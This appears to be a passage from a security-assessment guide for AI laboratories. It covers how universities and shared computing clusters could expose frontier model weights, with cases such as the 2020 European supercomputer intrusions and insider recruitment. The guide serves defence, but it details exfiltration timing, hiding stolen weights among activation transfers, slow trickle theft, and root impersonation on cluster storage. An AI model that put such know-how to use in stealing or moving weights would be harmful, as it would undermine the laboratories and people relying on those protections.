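Many universities let departments run their own servers. The credit rating agency Moody's, in *AI tools enable more sophisticated data breaches, heightening cyber risk* (2026), says this is one reason American universities are vulnerable, because academic units sometimes apply security controls inconsistently. The central security team may not even know what a research group is running. The Chronicle of Higher Education's *The Growing International Cyber Threat Facing Research Universities* includes remarks from a January 2026 forum sponsored by Wiz, a cloud security company. Anita Nikolich of the University of Illinois said that expensive research equipment is often separate from central IT and has no funding specifically for its security. Eric Zematis, the head of information security at Lehigh University, compared researchers to entrepreneurs. He said they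 often don't think to ask his team for help, and they go around him if he becomes an obstacle.

Personal laptops are a related problem, because a university can't easily install monitoring software or force updates on a machine it doesn't own. In the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), only 20 per cent of higher education institutions limited access to devices they owned, compared with 66 per cent of businesses. With remote access, the researcher's laptop usually holds the key or token that opens the laboratory's service. Malicious software on that laptop could copy the key or token without touching any university server.

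Universities also accept logins from one another. When a visitor signs in this way, the host's system sends the visitor's browser to the home university, which checks the password and returns a signed confirmation. The host never sees the password, and the visitor doesn't need an extra account, but the host depends on how carefully the home university checks passwords and closes accounts. Someone who steals a professor's login at one university may be able to use it at several.

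Universities often use single sign-on, which lets one login open many systems. Moody's warns that one stolen login can then expose email, staff records and other sensitive files at once. In November 2025, Harvard, Princeton and the University of Pennsylvania all reported breaches that began with deceptive phone calls. In such attacks, the caller pretends to be from the IT department and persuades the victim to read out a login code or approve a login. Callers can therefore get past a second login step that relies on these codes. A hardware security key protects better because it responds only to the genuine website and leaves the victim with no code to read out.

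Old accounts attract intruders because nobody notices a strange login. Several universities told the UK department's interviewers that they were closing large numbers of dormant alumni accounts. One had found about 150,000 that nobody had used in the last few years. Its security staff had long thought that keeping the accounts was unsustainable, but could make a strong case for deleting them only after attackers had used some.

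### Research links that avoid the firewall

A campus firewall inspects traffic between the university and the internet and blocks whatever its rules forbid. The inspection slows very large transfers. Equipment that can inspect traffic at the speeds research needs is too expensive for most research budgets, according to *Science DMZ* (Abhinit, Addleman and colleagues, 2022), a guide from Trusted CI, a US project that advises scientists on security.

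A Science DMZ is a separate part of the network that avoids this bottleneck. Engineers at ESnet, the US Department of Energy's research network, developed the design. The university places a few dedicated transfer servers near the edge of its network. According to ESnet's *Science DMZ Architecture*, outside data reach these servers through only two network devices, and a switch or router applies the security rules instead of a separate firewall. *What is Science DMZ*, from Australia's academic network operator AARNet, describes the basic idea as diverting large data flows around the institutional firewall.

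The switch's rules list permitted addresses, ports and protocols. The switch checks the address on each packet of data but not its contents. If a thief sends a stolen file to a permitted address, the switch lets it through.

An ESnet speaker quoted in CENIC's *Science DMZ as a Security Architecture* called it a misconception that a Science DMZ is meant to get around security controls, and added that lacking a firewall does not by itself make a network a Science DMZ. Transfer servers that do only one job give an intruder fewer programs to attack than an ordinary office computer does. ESnet's *Best Practices for Science DMZ Security* (2025) advises against a firewall for performance reasons and lists substitutes, including rules that filter traffic by address, intrusion-detection software, central storage of system logs and records of which machines exchanged data. It recommends "some or all"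 of these, depending on the sensitivity of the data, so a university can truthfully claim to follow the advice while using only a few of them.

The table gives an assessor something to request for each of these features, with an example of an answer that should cause concern.

| Feature | What to ask for | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Departmental servers | A list of every machine in the project, the person who updates each one, and confirmation from the central security team that it receives their logs | One of the students looks after that server |
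| Personal devices | The university's management record for each laptop that will connect to the model | People use their own laptops, but they all have strong passwords |
| Logins from partner universities | A list of project systems that accept them, and proof that each login requires a second step | Anyone from a member university can sign in |
| Old accounts | An export of every account that can reach the project, with its last login and its end date | IT closes accounts when the department remembers to tell it |
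| Fast research links | The current address rules, the permitted destinations, and a month of traffic records for the project's machines | We follow the standard design |

The requests are for records because a written policy may not be in force on the departmental server in question. An administrator who has the records can usually produce them within a day or two. If the university takes a month to find out who can log in, it probably wasn't checking who had access.

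### How long a stolen model takes to leave

Take again a model with a trillion weights, which fills 2 terabytes (2 × 10¹² bytes) at two bytes per weight. A byte has eight bits, so the thief must move 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. At 10 gigabits per second this takes

1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 10¹⁰ = 1,600 seconds,

or about 27 minutes. At 100 megabits per second it takes 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours.

Real transfers are slower than the link's nominal speed. Abhinit and colleagues consider 1 terabyte an hour a reasonable rate for a well-tuned 10-gigabit Science DMZ, so the same file would take about two hours. A thief could halve the file size and shorten the transfer by first storing each weight in one byte instead of two, which usually makes the model slightly worse.

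| Outgoing speed | Time for 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second, at full nominal speed | 27 minutes |
| 1 terabyte per hour, a realistic rate on the same link | 2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days |

A limit on outgoing traffic gives defenders more time to notice a theft. A theft that takes 27 minutes may be over before anyone reads the alert. At 100 megabits per second, the same transfer would run from six on Friday evening until Sunday afternoon, so a university whose security staff work only on weekdays could miss it. At 10 megabits per second, it would run through two working weeks.

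Limits on transfer speed do less against a patient intruder. Over the 26 months that UNC6508 was active at the medical research university, an intruder could have removed 2 terabytes at about 2.5 gigabytes a day, roughly the size of one high-definition film. A limit on the total data that may leave the machine is harder to get around, if the count doesn't reset every night.

Sending out 2 terabytes would be strange on an ordinary office network, but it may not be on a research network. Abhinit and colleagues describe research datasets of terabytes and even petabytes (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes). A telescope group may send more than 2 terabytes in a normal week. An alarm for every transfer of this size would go off so often that staff would learn to ignore it.

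AI research can also generate heavy traffic. Suppose a hypothetical model has 100 layers and produces 16,000 numbers, called activations, per layer for each word-piece it reads. At two bytes per number, saving them all takes 3.2 megabytes per word-piece, so the activations for about 625,000 word-pieces, the length of a few long novels, fill 2 terabytes. If the group regularly sends activations to a partner university, a transfer of stolen weights could look like another batch of them.

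It is therefore better to judge outgoing traffic by its source and destination than by its size. A machine that holds the weights has little need to contact the internet, so its administrators can block all outgoing connections except those to a few named addresses and keep the activations on the same system. Abhinit and colleagues recommend at least recording which machines communicate and reviewing those records regularly. Someone at the university should be able to name the project behind any large transfer from the last month.

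This does little to protect a group with only remote access, because text files are small. A million saved transcripts of 10 kilobytes each total 10 gigabytes, which a spy could copy out in under 14 minutes even at 100 megabits per second. A spy could send a file of working attacks on a model's safeguards in a single email. For these groups, accounts and laptops deserve most of the assessor's time.

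### What the UK survey found

The best recent figures on actual practice come from the UK survey, which interviewed 49 higher education institutions and 2,112 businesses by telephone between August and December 2025. Because the survey covered so few universities, their percentages can be off by up to 11.9 points either way. The education results are also unweighted, and the department does not treat them as official statistics.

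| | Higher education | Businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a breach or attack in the past 12 months | 98% | 43% |
| Use tools for security monitoring | 96% | 32% |
| Monitor user activity | 94% | 33% |
| Use two-factor login on at least some systems | 98% | 47% |
| Have a policy of installing security updates within 14 days | 84% | 34% |
| Hire or use testers to try to break in | 84% | 13% |
| Allow access only from their own devices | 20% | 66% |
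| Would tell suppliers about an incident | 18% | 47% |

All but one of the 49 universities had identified a breach or attack, but the question covered attempts as well as successful attacks, and phishing was by far the most common kind. One university told interviewers it didn't worry about 3,000 phishing emails as long as its systems blocked them. Universities were also three times as likely as businesses to use monitoring tools, so they would probably report more attacks even if attackers targeted both equally.

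Other results are harder to explain by better detection. For questions about what happened, the department grouped universities with further education colleges and counted only organisations that had identified a breach or attack. Of these, 17 per cent of universities and colleges reported that outsiders had got into files or networks without permission, compared with 2 per cent of businesses. Almost half of the universities and colleges reported some harm to their systems, compared with 19 per cent of businesses. Size accounts for part of the difference. Most British businesses are small, and a university with 30,000 accounts has many more chances of having one compromised than a shop with five.

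The same objection applies to the figures on which universities do better. About 45 per cent of universities had acted on all ten steps in the government's security guidance, compared with 3 per cent of all businesses but 30 per cent of large ones. Large businesses were about as likely as universities to have a formal security policy. The survey has no separate category for AI laboratories, so it can't show whether universities are easier to steal from than those laboratories.

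The last two rows of the table, which are the most useful here, suggest that a laboratory shouldn't expect a university to control its researchers' laptops or to report a break-in without being asked. The laboratory can address both problems in the access agreement by supplying the devices and setting a deadline for reporting any intrusion that affects the project.

### Security staff

Surveys suggest that universities lack the staff to run security controls. EDUCAUSE (2025), an American association for university technology, surveyed cybersecurity and privacy staff and held focus groups. Of the respondents, 21 per cent said that their unit had enough staff to meet its goals and 68 per cent reported excessive workloads, according to EdTech Magazine (2025). They were judging their own workloads, so their answers may be biased. The problem is also common outside universities, as ISACA (2025),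 a professional association, found that 55 per cent of cybersecurity teams across industries were understaffed. The two surveys asked different questions, so the gap between their results does not measure how much worse off universities are.

The security company Sophos (2026) surveyed organisations about ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. In higher education, 53 per cent of respondents said they had lacked the skills to detect and stop the attack in time, compared with 35 per cent across all sectors. Sophos sells services that fill this gap. Ransomware is also usually obvious to its victims, while a spy who quietly copied files would be harder to notice.

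British universities seem better staffed for security than the further education colleges that surveys often group them with. Jisc's *Cyber-attacks against UK education and research are growing more complex and sophisticated* reports that 92 per cent of higher education providers have dedicated security staff, against 37 per cent of further education colleges. Jisc, which runs the UK's academic network, recorded seven major incidents across universities, colleges and research bodies in 2025, down from 17 the year before. Total incidents rose from over 11,000 to over 16,000 in the same period, which also suggests that the number of attacks is a poor measure of damage.

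"Dedicated staff" can mean one person. A university employee told the UK department's interviewers that his or her team had shrunk from five people to one, and that nobody was left to install updates proactively. An assessor should ask how many people watch for intrusions, at what hours, and who covers when they are away. Even a good team has limits against a foreign intelligence service, and Zematis said that his own university "really doesn't compete with China".

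### NIST SP 800-171 and two settlements

American universities that do defence research have to meet a standard called NIST SP 800-171. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, wrote it for organisations outside the federal government that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. It covers, among other things, who may log in, what activity the organisation records and how it responds to a break-in. Defence contracts have required it since 2017, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*.

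A contractor writes a security plan for the system that holds the information, checks it against the requirements and sends the Defense Department a score. The maximum is 110, and each unmet requirement lowers the score by between one and five points. The contractor must also plan how to fix what it hasn't met. For years the department largely relied on contractors' own scores, but the newer Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme requires some contractors to use an outside assessor.

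The standard doesn't automatically protect anything that an AI laboratory shares, because a company's model is not government information, but the laboratory can write the requirements into its agreement with a university. Even a perfect score would not show that a system could keep out a determined state-sponsored attacker. NIST published a stricter supplement, SP 800-172, to address such attackers.

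Two universities have paid to settle claims that they fell short of these obligations. In October 2024, Pennsylvania State University agreed to pay $1.25 million over allegations that it failed to put required controls in place between 2018 and 2023 under 15 contracts or subcontracts involving the Defense Department or NASA. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *The Pennsylvania State University Agrees to Pay $1.25M*, Penn State disclosed in the scores it submitted that controls were missing, but allegedly misrepresented when it would add them. The government also alleged that, for some of the work, the university used a cloud provider that did not meet the Defense Department's requirements.

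Penn State admitted no wrongdoing. It said that its research sponsors had not suggested that any of the information was ever compromised, and that the government's concerns were mainly about documentation (Rushton, *Penn State to Pay $1.25M to Settle Claims It Failed to Comply*). The law firm Crowell & Moring (2024) noted that the settlement does not mention restitution, unlike nearly all earlier ones of its kind. The firm thinks this may be because the government had difficulty showing actual damages without a breach.

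The Georgia Tech case, which ended in September 2025 with a payment of $875,000, involved more basic allegations. The government alleged that a research group called Astrolavos did not install, update or run anti-virus tools on its computers and networks until December 2021, although it was doing sensitive cyber-defence research for the military. It also alleged that the group had no security plan until at least February 2020. If the allegations are true, a group can be expert in security and still neglect its own machines. The same could be true of an applicant team that studies attacks on AI.

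The government also alleged that Georgia Tech had submitted a false score of 98 for the whole campus. According to the complaint, the university had no campus-wide IT system and based the score on a "fictitious" environment. Georgia Tech denied the allegations from the outset and settled without admitting liability, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Tech settles federal lawsuit after alleged cybersecurity violations* (2025) reported.

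No court decided whether either university had done what the government claimed. The Justice Department calls the claims allegations only in both announcements, and neither announcement mentions stolen data. Two settlements also can't show how many universities fail to meet the standard. Both cases began with whistleblowers who had worked in the universities' technology or security teams, and a university where nobody complained may be no better.

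The score of 98 is disputed, but it still gives an assessor reason to ask which system a score describes. A good answer names the machines, the date of the assessment and the person who carried it out. Speaking privately to the machines' administrators also helps, since they may know of problems that the compliance office has missed or would prefer not to discuss.

### When the campus average does not apply

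Some universities keep defence work on a separate network, with its own accounts and managed computers, and have outsiders audit it. A group that works entirely inside such a network may be much better protected than the rest of its campus. For instance, the UK survey's figure on personal devices would not apply to that group. It would be a mistake to refuse the group because universities in general have open networks.

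The opposite mistake is to accept a research group because its university has a secure network somewhere. According to *School's Back in Session* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the whistleblowers in the Georgia Tech case alleged failings across the university, while the Justice Department aimed its complaint mainly at one group. Security can differ between groups at the same university, so the assessor has to check the systems the group actually uses for its work.

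Checking campus networks and accounts means asking where the researchers will open the model, save its outputs and discuss the results. If they run experiments on the audited network but share the transcripts through ordinary university email, an intruder who gets into the email system, as UNC6508 did, can read them without entering the audited network. If the group connects remotely from personal laptops, the defence network across campus does not protect it.

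## How to check shared computing clusters

A hosted copy, in which the host institution stores and runs the weights, needs far more computing power than an office server has. A university would probably run it on the shared cluster, where hundreds of people from other departments also run programs. Anyone assessing the university therefore needs to know where on the cluster the weights would be stored and who could read them there.

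### Following one job through a cluster

Suppose a researcher wants to run a model whose weights fill 2 terabytes. The researcher uses SSH, the standard program for controlling a distant machine, to connect from a laptop to one of the few login computers that all the cluster's users share. The researcher then copies the weights to the shared storage through a login computer or a separate transfer server. SSH encrypts the weights on the way, but they arrive in readable form.

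The researcher then writes a short script that specifies the program, the location of the weights and the required number of graphics processors (the chips that do most of a large model's arithmetic). The script goes into a queue. The software that runs the queue, often Slurm, never holds the weights. But by default, Slurm lets every user list everyone else's jobs, including the owner's name and the machines in use, so an intruder with any account could learn who runs large AI jobs and on which machines.

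When enough processors are free, the job starts on one or more compute nodes, the computers that do the work. Each node loads its share of the weights into ordinary memory and then into the memory of its graphics processors, where the weights are normally unencrypted. Researchers sometimes copy the weights to a disk inside the node so that they load faster. That copy can remain after the job ends unless the cluster deletes it automatically.

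The job writes its results back to the shared storage. If the researcher has saved a whole fine-tuned model, the storage now holds another file about as valuable as the original.

| Stage | Where the weights are | Form | Who could read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login computer | There only while the researcher copies them | Readable | The researcher and administrators |
| Queue | Not there; the script gives their location | None | Nobody, though other users may see that the job exists |
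| Compute node | In memory, and sometimes on a local disk | Readable | The researcher, administrators, and any intruder with administrator rights on that node |
| Shared storage | The complete file, any fine-tuned versions and perhaps backups | Readable unless the group encrypts them | The researcher, colleagues with permission, administrators, and often an intruder with administrator rights on any node |

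Other users of a cluster normally can't open a researcher's model files, because the storage system checks permissions. But the researcher can make a whole folder readable to everyone with one command, perhaps to share something in it with a colleague. Administrators can read everything, and the supplier's engineers may have the same access while they repair the cluster.

The last entry in the table is the most worrying. On many clusters, the storage system relies on each node to identify the user requesting a file. An intruder who gains administrator rights (called root) on one node can make it identify that user as the researcher. Some clusters refuse requests from root, but the intruder can switch to the researcher's account first. A flaw on one computer may therefore expose every group's files.

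*High-Performance Computing Security* (NIST SP 800-223, 2024), by Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, divides a cluster into zones for access, computing, storage and management. Administrators configure all the other machines from the management zone. A researcher's job never passes through that zone, so a researcher who describes the cluster may leave it out. An intruder there could reach everything else, so the assessor should ask who can log in to it and from where.

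### The intrusions of May 2020

In May 2020, academic computing centres across Europe disconnected their supercomputers after finding that intruders had been moving from one to the next. This is the best documented break-in on shared clusters.

The intruders relied on researchers' habit of using the same SSH keys on many clusters. Instead of typing a password for each machine, a user can create a pair of keys, keep the private one and put the public one on every cluster where they have an account. The user can protect the private key with a passphrase but may leave it blank, and the administrator of a remote cluster can't tell whether the key is protected. In *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*, an account of the response he directed at the University of Bath, Davenport (2026) explains that heavy users collect accounts on as many machines as they can. SSH also keeps files in each user's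 folder that list the other machines and how to reach them.

An intruder with one stolen login could therefore enter a cluster, use a software flaw to gain root, read everybody's keys, and look up where those keys worked. *Extending an Open-Source Federated Identity Management System for Enhanced HPC Security* (Buchmüller, Raffeiner and colleagues, 2020) describes the intrusions from the point of view of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. The intruders left a backdoor that gave root to any user who ran it. They collected private keys, scrambled passwords, databases from password managers, records of typed commands, and configuration files that contained passwords. They immediately used the keys that had no passphrase, and may have tried to crack the others on their own machines.

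A group with only remote access to a laboratory's model could also lose its access key this way if the key is in its scripts on the cluster. The intruders collected that sort of file.

In a talk on the same work, Buchmüller (2020) dated the break-ins to between November 2019 and March 2020, so some centres had intruders for months before they noticed. In LRZ's *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020), Dieter Kranzlmüller, director of the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich, said that his staff would notice at once if power use jumped or large amounts of data left unannounced. That would help against someone copying out terabytes, but not against a backdoor, which uses almost no power and sends almost no data.

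The warning also spread slowly. Staff at ARCHER, the national supercomputer in Edinburgh, learned of the danger from its manufacturer, Cray, whose German branch had heard from the Jülich centre. At Bath, Davenport found that the email system was marking messages about the incident as spam. A laboratory that keeps model weights on a cluster would therefore want a named person there who must phone it with such warnings.

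The table shows how long some of the machines were cut off and what their operators did about it.

| Machine | Cut off from users | Steps towards reopening |
|---|---|---|
| ARCHER, Edinburgh | 11 to 21 May | Replaced all passwords and keys, restored local files to an earlier state, and required both a password and a key |
| Balena, Bath | 13 to 22 May | Made recent users change passwords and updated the existing operating system |
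| SuperMUC-NG, Leibniz centre | From mid-May; still cut off on 1 June | Planned new passwords and keys, and access only from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. |
| ForHLR II and bwUniCluster 2.0, Karlsruhe | Mid-May to mid-June | Reinstalled the systems and at first banned SSH keys |

The ARCHER dates come from Simpson, Whiting and colleagues (2020), in *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report*. SuperMUC-NG kept running jobs while it was offline, but its users couldn't collect the results. An earlier machine called Isambard went offline although its operators had no evidence that intruders had got in, according to HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020).

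Bath reopened Balena without knowing which flaw the intruders had used to gain root. Davenport thinks it was probably one that nobody had yet patched. But Buchmüller reported that attack programs found on two other clusters seemed to derive from published code for flaws catalogued in 2017 and 2018. If so, ordinary updates might have stopped the intruders there. Clusters are awkward to update because administrators must wait for running jobs to finish. At Bath this could take a week or more, and the university updated its machine once a year.

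### Why the 2020 case isn't espionage

Early reports said that the intruders wanted to mine cryptocurrency, which means earning digital money through heavy computation, here at the universities' expense. That was the apparent aim at the sites where mining software was found. EGI (2020), a European federation of research computing centres, reported such software "in some instances". Duo's *Supercomputer sites still struggling after attacks* distinguishes attacks that installed mining software from those that installed only a backdoor. On at least one machine, the mining program ran only at night to avoid notice.

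The motive for the other attacks is still unknown. Cado Security's *Recent Attacks Against Supercomputers* (2020) argued that mining, if confirmed, would point to criminals seeking money. Buchmüller and colleagues found no mining software on most of the affected systems, and Davenport suspects that the mining was camouflage. The intruders connected through computers at universities in Shanghai and Kraków, but those were probably hijacked too, so their location is weak evidence of who was responsible. Kranzlmüller said there was no evidence that the attacks came from China.

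Nobody has publicly tied the intrusions to a government or shown that the intruders took research, so the case should be kept separate from the espionage campaigns against universities. But it shows how much access an intruder can gain from one stolen login. Someone with root access to a cluster that held a readable weights file could have opened the file, whatever their motive. Balena had a policy of "No sensitive data on HPC" (high-performance computing). An assessor should find out whether the applicant's cluster has a similar rule, because hosting a copy of the weights there would break it.

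### Second login steps and reserved machines

Karlsruhe added a second login step within six weeks of the intrusions. Users had to enter a one-time code, after which their SSH keys worked for an hour. Cirrus, a cluster in Edinburgh, did not introduce one-time codes until November 2023, and RWTH Aachen (2024) did not make a second step compulsory until January 2024. British research software engineers had asked in 2020 whether the measure was overkill, since it interrupts programs that submit jobs automatically.

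Karlsruhe lets automated work log in without a code by using a special key. An administrator must approve each key, which lasts only a month and can run only a single command from a few listed addresses. This arrangement would have made most of the keys stolen in 2020 useless. It protects less against someone who controls the researcher's laptop and can act during the hour after a genuine login.

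A cluster can also reserve nodes for one group, so that no one else's programs run beside the model. This gives an intruder with an ordinary account less chance of reaching the node's memory. But reserved nodes usually still share login computers, storage and administrators with the rest of the cluster. If the storage accepts requests from every node, an intruder can copy the model file through a node that isn't reserved. A university that offers reserved nodes should be able to show that other nodes can't reach the storage they use.

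### Encrypted storage

Universities often say that their storage is encrypted, so the assessor has to ask who holds the key. With ordinary disk encryption, the storage server holds it and decrypts the file for anyone who appears to have permission. This encryption protects the weights if someone steals or throws away a disk, but not if someone uses a stolen login.

Encryption is stronger if the research group encrypts the weights before storing them and keeps the key elsewhere. Storage administrators and people who obtain a backup then see only encrypted data. However, the job needs the key when it starts, which may be when nobody is there to enter it. Saving the key in the same folder as the weights solves this, but anyone who can read the folder can then decrypt them. A separate server can release the key only to an approved job, but an intruder with root access to the node can still copy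 the weights from memory while the job runs.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave closes off the whole path a spy could use to reach a model and copy it out. It has its own login computers, storage and nodes, admits only named users, and has no open connection to the internet. Researchers work on the model inside the enclave. To take out a graph or a table, they put the file in a holding area, where a person or a program checks it before releasing it.

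This is the best protection on the list against theft of the complete file. If the enclave releases at most a gigabyte a day, removing 2 terabytes would take more than five years. It is less effective against small secrets. A list of working attacks on the model's safeguards is itself a research result, so it wouldn't look out of place. The checker also can't easily tell a large table of activations from a stolen piece of the weights.

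The enclave's administrators also remain a risk, because they can change its rules and may be able to read its memory. Enclaves built for medical records have usually had to stop curious or careless researchers from identifying patients, rather than keep out a foreign intelligence service. An assessor should ask whether one administrator acting alone can let data out of the enclave, and who would see the record of it.

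### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to let a program run on a machine without trusting its administrator. The processor keeps a protected area of memory encrypted and decrypts the data only inside the chip. Before the model starts, the processor produces a signed statement of what hardware and software are running. The laboratory checks the statement and, if it matches what was agreed, sends the protected area the key that unlocks the weights. An administrator with root access to the node would see only encrypted memory.

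Nvidia's H100, the company's first graphics processor to support confidential computing, receives data in encrypted form but stores it unencrypted in its own memory, which the chip blocks the rest of the computer from accessing. A very large model also has to run on many processors, often in several servers, and the traffic between them needs protection too. An assessor should ask whether the protection covers the model as it will run or was tested on only one chip.

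Physical access is another weakness. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a processor and its memory, and extracted the secret keys that Intel and AMD systems use to prove they are protected. Someone with those keys could make an unprotected machine look protected and trick the laboratory into sending it the weights. The attack requires physical access to the hardware, so server room locks still matter.

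Confidential computing does not protect a model from an authorized researcher who misuses it or a thief who has that researcher's login. The laboratory can reduce this risk by approving only software that answers questions about the model and has no command for exporting it. That would rule out some research, because people who study a model's internals tend to want to change the software every day.

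### What NIST's guidance can settle

Clusters differ so much that two universities can follow the same advice and end up with very different machines. NIST (2024) says this variety is one reason operators find it hard to share security solutions, and offers SP 800-223 as a common vocabulary. An assessor will find it useful mainly for checking that the university has described every part of the cluster.

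Its successor, SP 800-234, is closer to a checklist. The guide, which NIST (2026) published in final form in May, adapts 60 security controls from the agency's general catalogue for high-performance computing. It builds on the catalogue's "moderate" baseline, a standard set of protections. The adaptation matters because administrators can otherwise dismiss a rule written for office computers as impossible on a cluster. A university can go through the 60 controls and say which it has adopted, which it has changed, and why.

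The US government uses a moderate security baseline for systems whose compromise would do serious harm, and a high baseline where the harm would be severe or catastrophic. SP 800-234 builds on the moderate baseline, so a laboratory that puts the weights of its best model in the high category should ask for more. Nobody certifies that a cluster follows the guide, so the assessor still needs an outside test or the cluster's records to check.

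### Isambard-AI and the US secure resource

The University of Bristol runs Isambard-AI, a cluster designed from scratch, for the British government's AI research programme. It is a different machine from the Isambard of 2020, with 5,448 Nvidia processors, and entered full service in July 2025. The government promised its AI Security Institute priority access to the cluster.

Users log in through their home institutions with a second authentication step, and then receive an SSH certificate that expires after some hours. An intruder therefore can't get in with only a key found in an old folder, which is mainly how the 2020 intrusions spread. But the machine relies on hundreds of institutions to check their own users properly. It is also an open research facility shared by many projects, and good login controls don't make it a secure enclave. A group that wants to keep a laboratory's weights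 there would have to show what separates its storage from everyone else's.

The United States government has tried to provide the separation itself. The National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time, began as a pilot in January 2024, with a secure part led by the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy. The department's Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee contributed to the pilot and runs a protected environment called CITADEL on its supercomputers. Projects in CITADEL use separate login computers and storage, and users can connect only from network addresses approved in advance. In 2025 the National Science Foundation invited proposals for a centre to run a permanent version of the resource.

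CITADEL handles medical records and technical data under US export controls, so its operators have experience with information that other users must not see. Following the rules for those data doesn't show whether the environment would withstand a state-sponsored actor trying to steal model weights. Still, a university group that can get time in such an environment may be a better candidate for a hosted copy than a group with its own larger cluster.

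### Which groups could run a frontier model

Most groups could not use a hosted copy if a laboratory offered one. Developers of the leading closed models don't publish their sizes, but the open-weight model Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights, like the 2-terabyte model in the example. To run, such a model needs 2 terabytes of memory on graphics processors. A common server holds eight processors with 80 gigabytes each, or 640 gigabytes in all:

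2,000 ÷ 640 ≈ 3.1,

so the group needs four such servers, or 32 processors, for a single running copy. Storing each weight in one byte would reduce this to two servers.

Fine-tuning a model takes more memory than running it. Standard methods that adjust every weight need about 16 bytes per weight, because they also store gradients and running averages. A model with a trillion weights would therefore need 16 terabytes, or 200 processors across 25 servers, not counting memory for the training text. Methods that train only a small set of added weights need much less, but still enough to hold the model.

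Few academics have this much equipment to themselves. Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University surveyed 50 academic researchers in 2024, and typical respondents could use between one and eight processors at a time. The sample was small and hardware has improved since, but the gap is large. National machines have enough capacity to close it. Isambard-AI has about 96 gigabytes of fast memory per processor, so the example model would occupy 24 processors, less than 0.5 per cent of the machine. The difficulty is getting an allocation that lasts long enough, under conditions the laboratory accepts.

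If a group also rents servers from a cloud company, the assessor would have to examine the cloud account as well as the campus.

An application for a hosted copy should therefore identify the machine and its administrators and state how many processors it has. If the group can't provide these details, the laboratory has no reason to send it the weights, and the assessor can go straight to the checks for remote access. Those checks still cover the cluster if the group saves transcripts or activations there, or leaves a login in one of its scripts.

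## How to assess visiting scholars, students and staff

Network and cluster protections mainly stop outsiders. An insider already has an account and a door pass, and knows which folder matters. University groups also take in new people constantly. A doctoral student may stay for several years, a visiting scholar for six months and a summer intern for ten weeks. No government will ever approach most of them, but an assessor needs to know how governments reach the others and what a university may lawfully do about it.

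### How governments reach people inside a university

A spy service can recruit someone who already works at an institution. In early 2026 the heads of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, and the National Cyber Security Centre warned leaders of more than 70 universities that Chinese agents use LinkedIn and offers of money to recruit academic staff and students, according to The Independent's *Universities and politicians briefed on China and Russia spy threat*. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, had earlier said that suspected Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain, as City AM's *MI5 boss warns British businesses over Chinese spying risk* reported. Most of those people presumably ignored the approach.

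In 2022 an American jury convicted one such recruit, Ji Chaoqun, who had come from China to study electrical engineering at the Illinois Institute of Technology. An officer of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence service, asked him for background reports on eight potential recruits, some of whom worked for defence contractors. Ji bought the reports online and sent them to China, and a judge later sentenced him to eight years in prison. The case did not involve research from his university. A member of an AI group could do a similar job by reporting who has access to a laboratory's model.

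Visitors can also hide an affiliation. *Former University of Michigan researcher accused of hiding Chinese military drone ties* (Terrill, 2026) describes a criminal complaint filed in May 2026 against Chuan Wang, a Chinese citizen. Wang came to Michigan in 2012 to study aircraft wings that bend in flight, and wrote on his visa application that he planned to develop a radio-controlled model aeroplane. Investigators allege that he ran Tianxun, which makes drones for the Chinese military, and that he denied any involvement in military products when customs officers interviewed him in 2023. They say his phone held thousands of documents about drones and a message confirming a payment from a Chinese military bureau.

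All of this is alleged, and Wang had not yet appeared in court on the charges of making false statements when Terrill wrote on 18 May. The complaint, as Terrill describes it, doesn't accuse him of taking anything from Michigan. The earliest online records that investigators cite date from 2015, three years after he arrived, so a background check in 2012 might have found nothing. Many of the records were in Chinese. A university that asks about other jobs only once, and searches only in English, could miss a similar case.

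Terrill also reports that Wang was the twelfth Chinese national linked to Michigan whom prosecutors had charged in a national security case since 2023. Of the other eleven, five were accused of smuggling biological material, five of photographing military equipment and one of voting illegally. None of these accusations, as described, involves stealing the university's research.

Governments also pay researchers abroad through talent programmes, which offer full-time or part-time posts in the sponsoring country. Charles Lieber, a chemist at Harvard, signed a contract with Wuhan University of Technology under China's Thousand Talents Plan that offered him up to $50,000 a month and more than $1.5 million to set up a research facility in Wuhan. In December 2021 a jury convicted him of tax offences and of lying to US authorities about his involvement. Prosecutors didn't accuse him of passing on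 secrets. A disclosed talent contract is not evidence of theft, but the second employer may expect a share of the researcher's work. The assessor should ask every member of the group, including its professor, for a list of current posts and contracts.

The last route is pressure on relatives. Zhihao Kong, a Chinese graduate student at Purdue University, told the news organisation ProPublica in 2021 that MSS officers had visited his parents after he praised the Tiananmen Square protesters online. No court has tested his account. ClearanceJobs reports that, according to the think tank UK-China Transparency, Chinese officials pressed students in Britain to monitor their classmates, and some students told professors they had been asked to spy. These accounts mostly concern political speech. They make it plausible that an official could pressure a student's parents to obtain files from an AI group,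 but they don't document a case.

Officials can also pressure a whole university. In April 2024, three Chinese officials threatened employees of Sheffield Hallam University and demanded that it stop a research project, according to Neil Ashdown's guest commentary for RUSI, *The Government Needs to Send a Wake-Up Call on Research Security*. Lawyers for Laura Murphy, a professor who studied forced labour in China, say internal documents link such threats to restrictions on her research. The university blamed a "complex set of circumstances", including trouble getting insurance, and denied that commercial interests in China were the reason, according to Storey's *University chiefs warned over growing 'interference' threats from China*. It later apologised to Murphy.

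### MI5's warnings and the hidden funder

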